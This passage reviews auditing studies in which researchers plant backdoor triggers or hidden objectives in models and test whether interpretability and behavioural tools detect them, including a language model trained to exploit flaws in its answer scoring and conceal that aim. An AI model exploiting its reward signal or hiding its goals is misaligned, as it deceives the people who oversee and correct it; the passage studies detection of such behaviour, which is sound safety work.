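Researchers rarely know which features a network uses, so they can't easily tell whether an internal tool has given the right explanation. They can get around this by planting a feature and testing whether a tool can detect it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier to give chosen wrong labels in response to 12 triggers, such as a small sticker, a visual style or an ordinary object in the scene. They tested 16 methods that highlight the parts of an image responsible for an answer. These methods often failed to pick out the trigger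 even in images that contained it, which is a much easier task than discovering an unknown flaw.

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a similar contest with a language model in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They had trained the model to exploit known flaws in the scoring of its answers and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth team could only ask the model questions and failed. Sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data both helped, so the result does not isolate the value of internal evidence.

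*AuditBench* (2026) made a broader comparison. An AI agent used different sets of tools to investigate 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used another model to generate many varied prompts. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent, which had to decide when to use them and how to interpret the results.

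These contests favour behavioural tools in one respect, because each planted behaviour appears in the output given the right input. Some internal differences don't appear in the output for any input, as in Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks.
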